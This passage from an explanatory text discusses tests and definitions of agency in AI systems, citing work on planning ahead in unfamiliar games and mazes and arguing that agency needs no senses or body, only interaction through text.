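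GPT-6 Astra wrote programs to predict what would happen in unfamiliar games, which fits Butlin's stronger condition, searching ahead. Written reasoning alone is weaker evidence of searching ahead, because in Okcu and colleagues' maze the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning, so much of the text came after the choice.

None of these tests or accounts requires an agent to have senses or a body. MacDermott and colleagues require something the system can affect, and Butlin requires interaction and reward, all of which can take place through text. Senses matter indirectly in Kenton and colleagues' test, because a system can't respond to a change it can't detect. If someone swaps the salt and the sugar, a cook who tastes the batter will notice, but a text-only model directing the cook would keep asking for the wrong jar until someone told it how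 the batter tasted.
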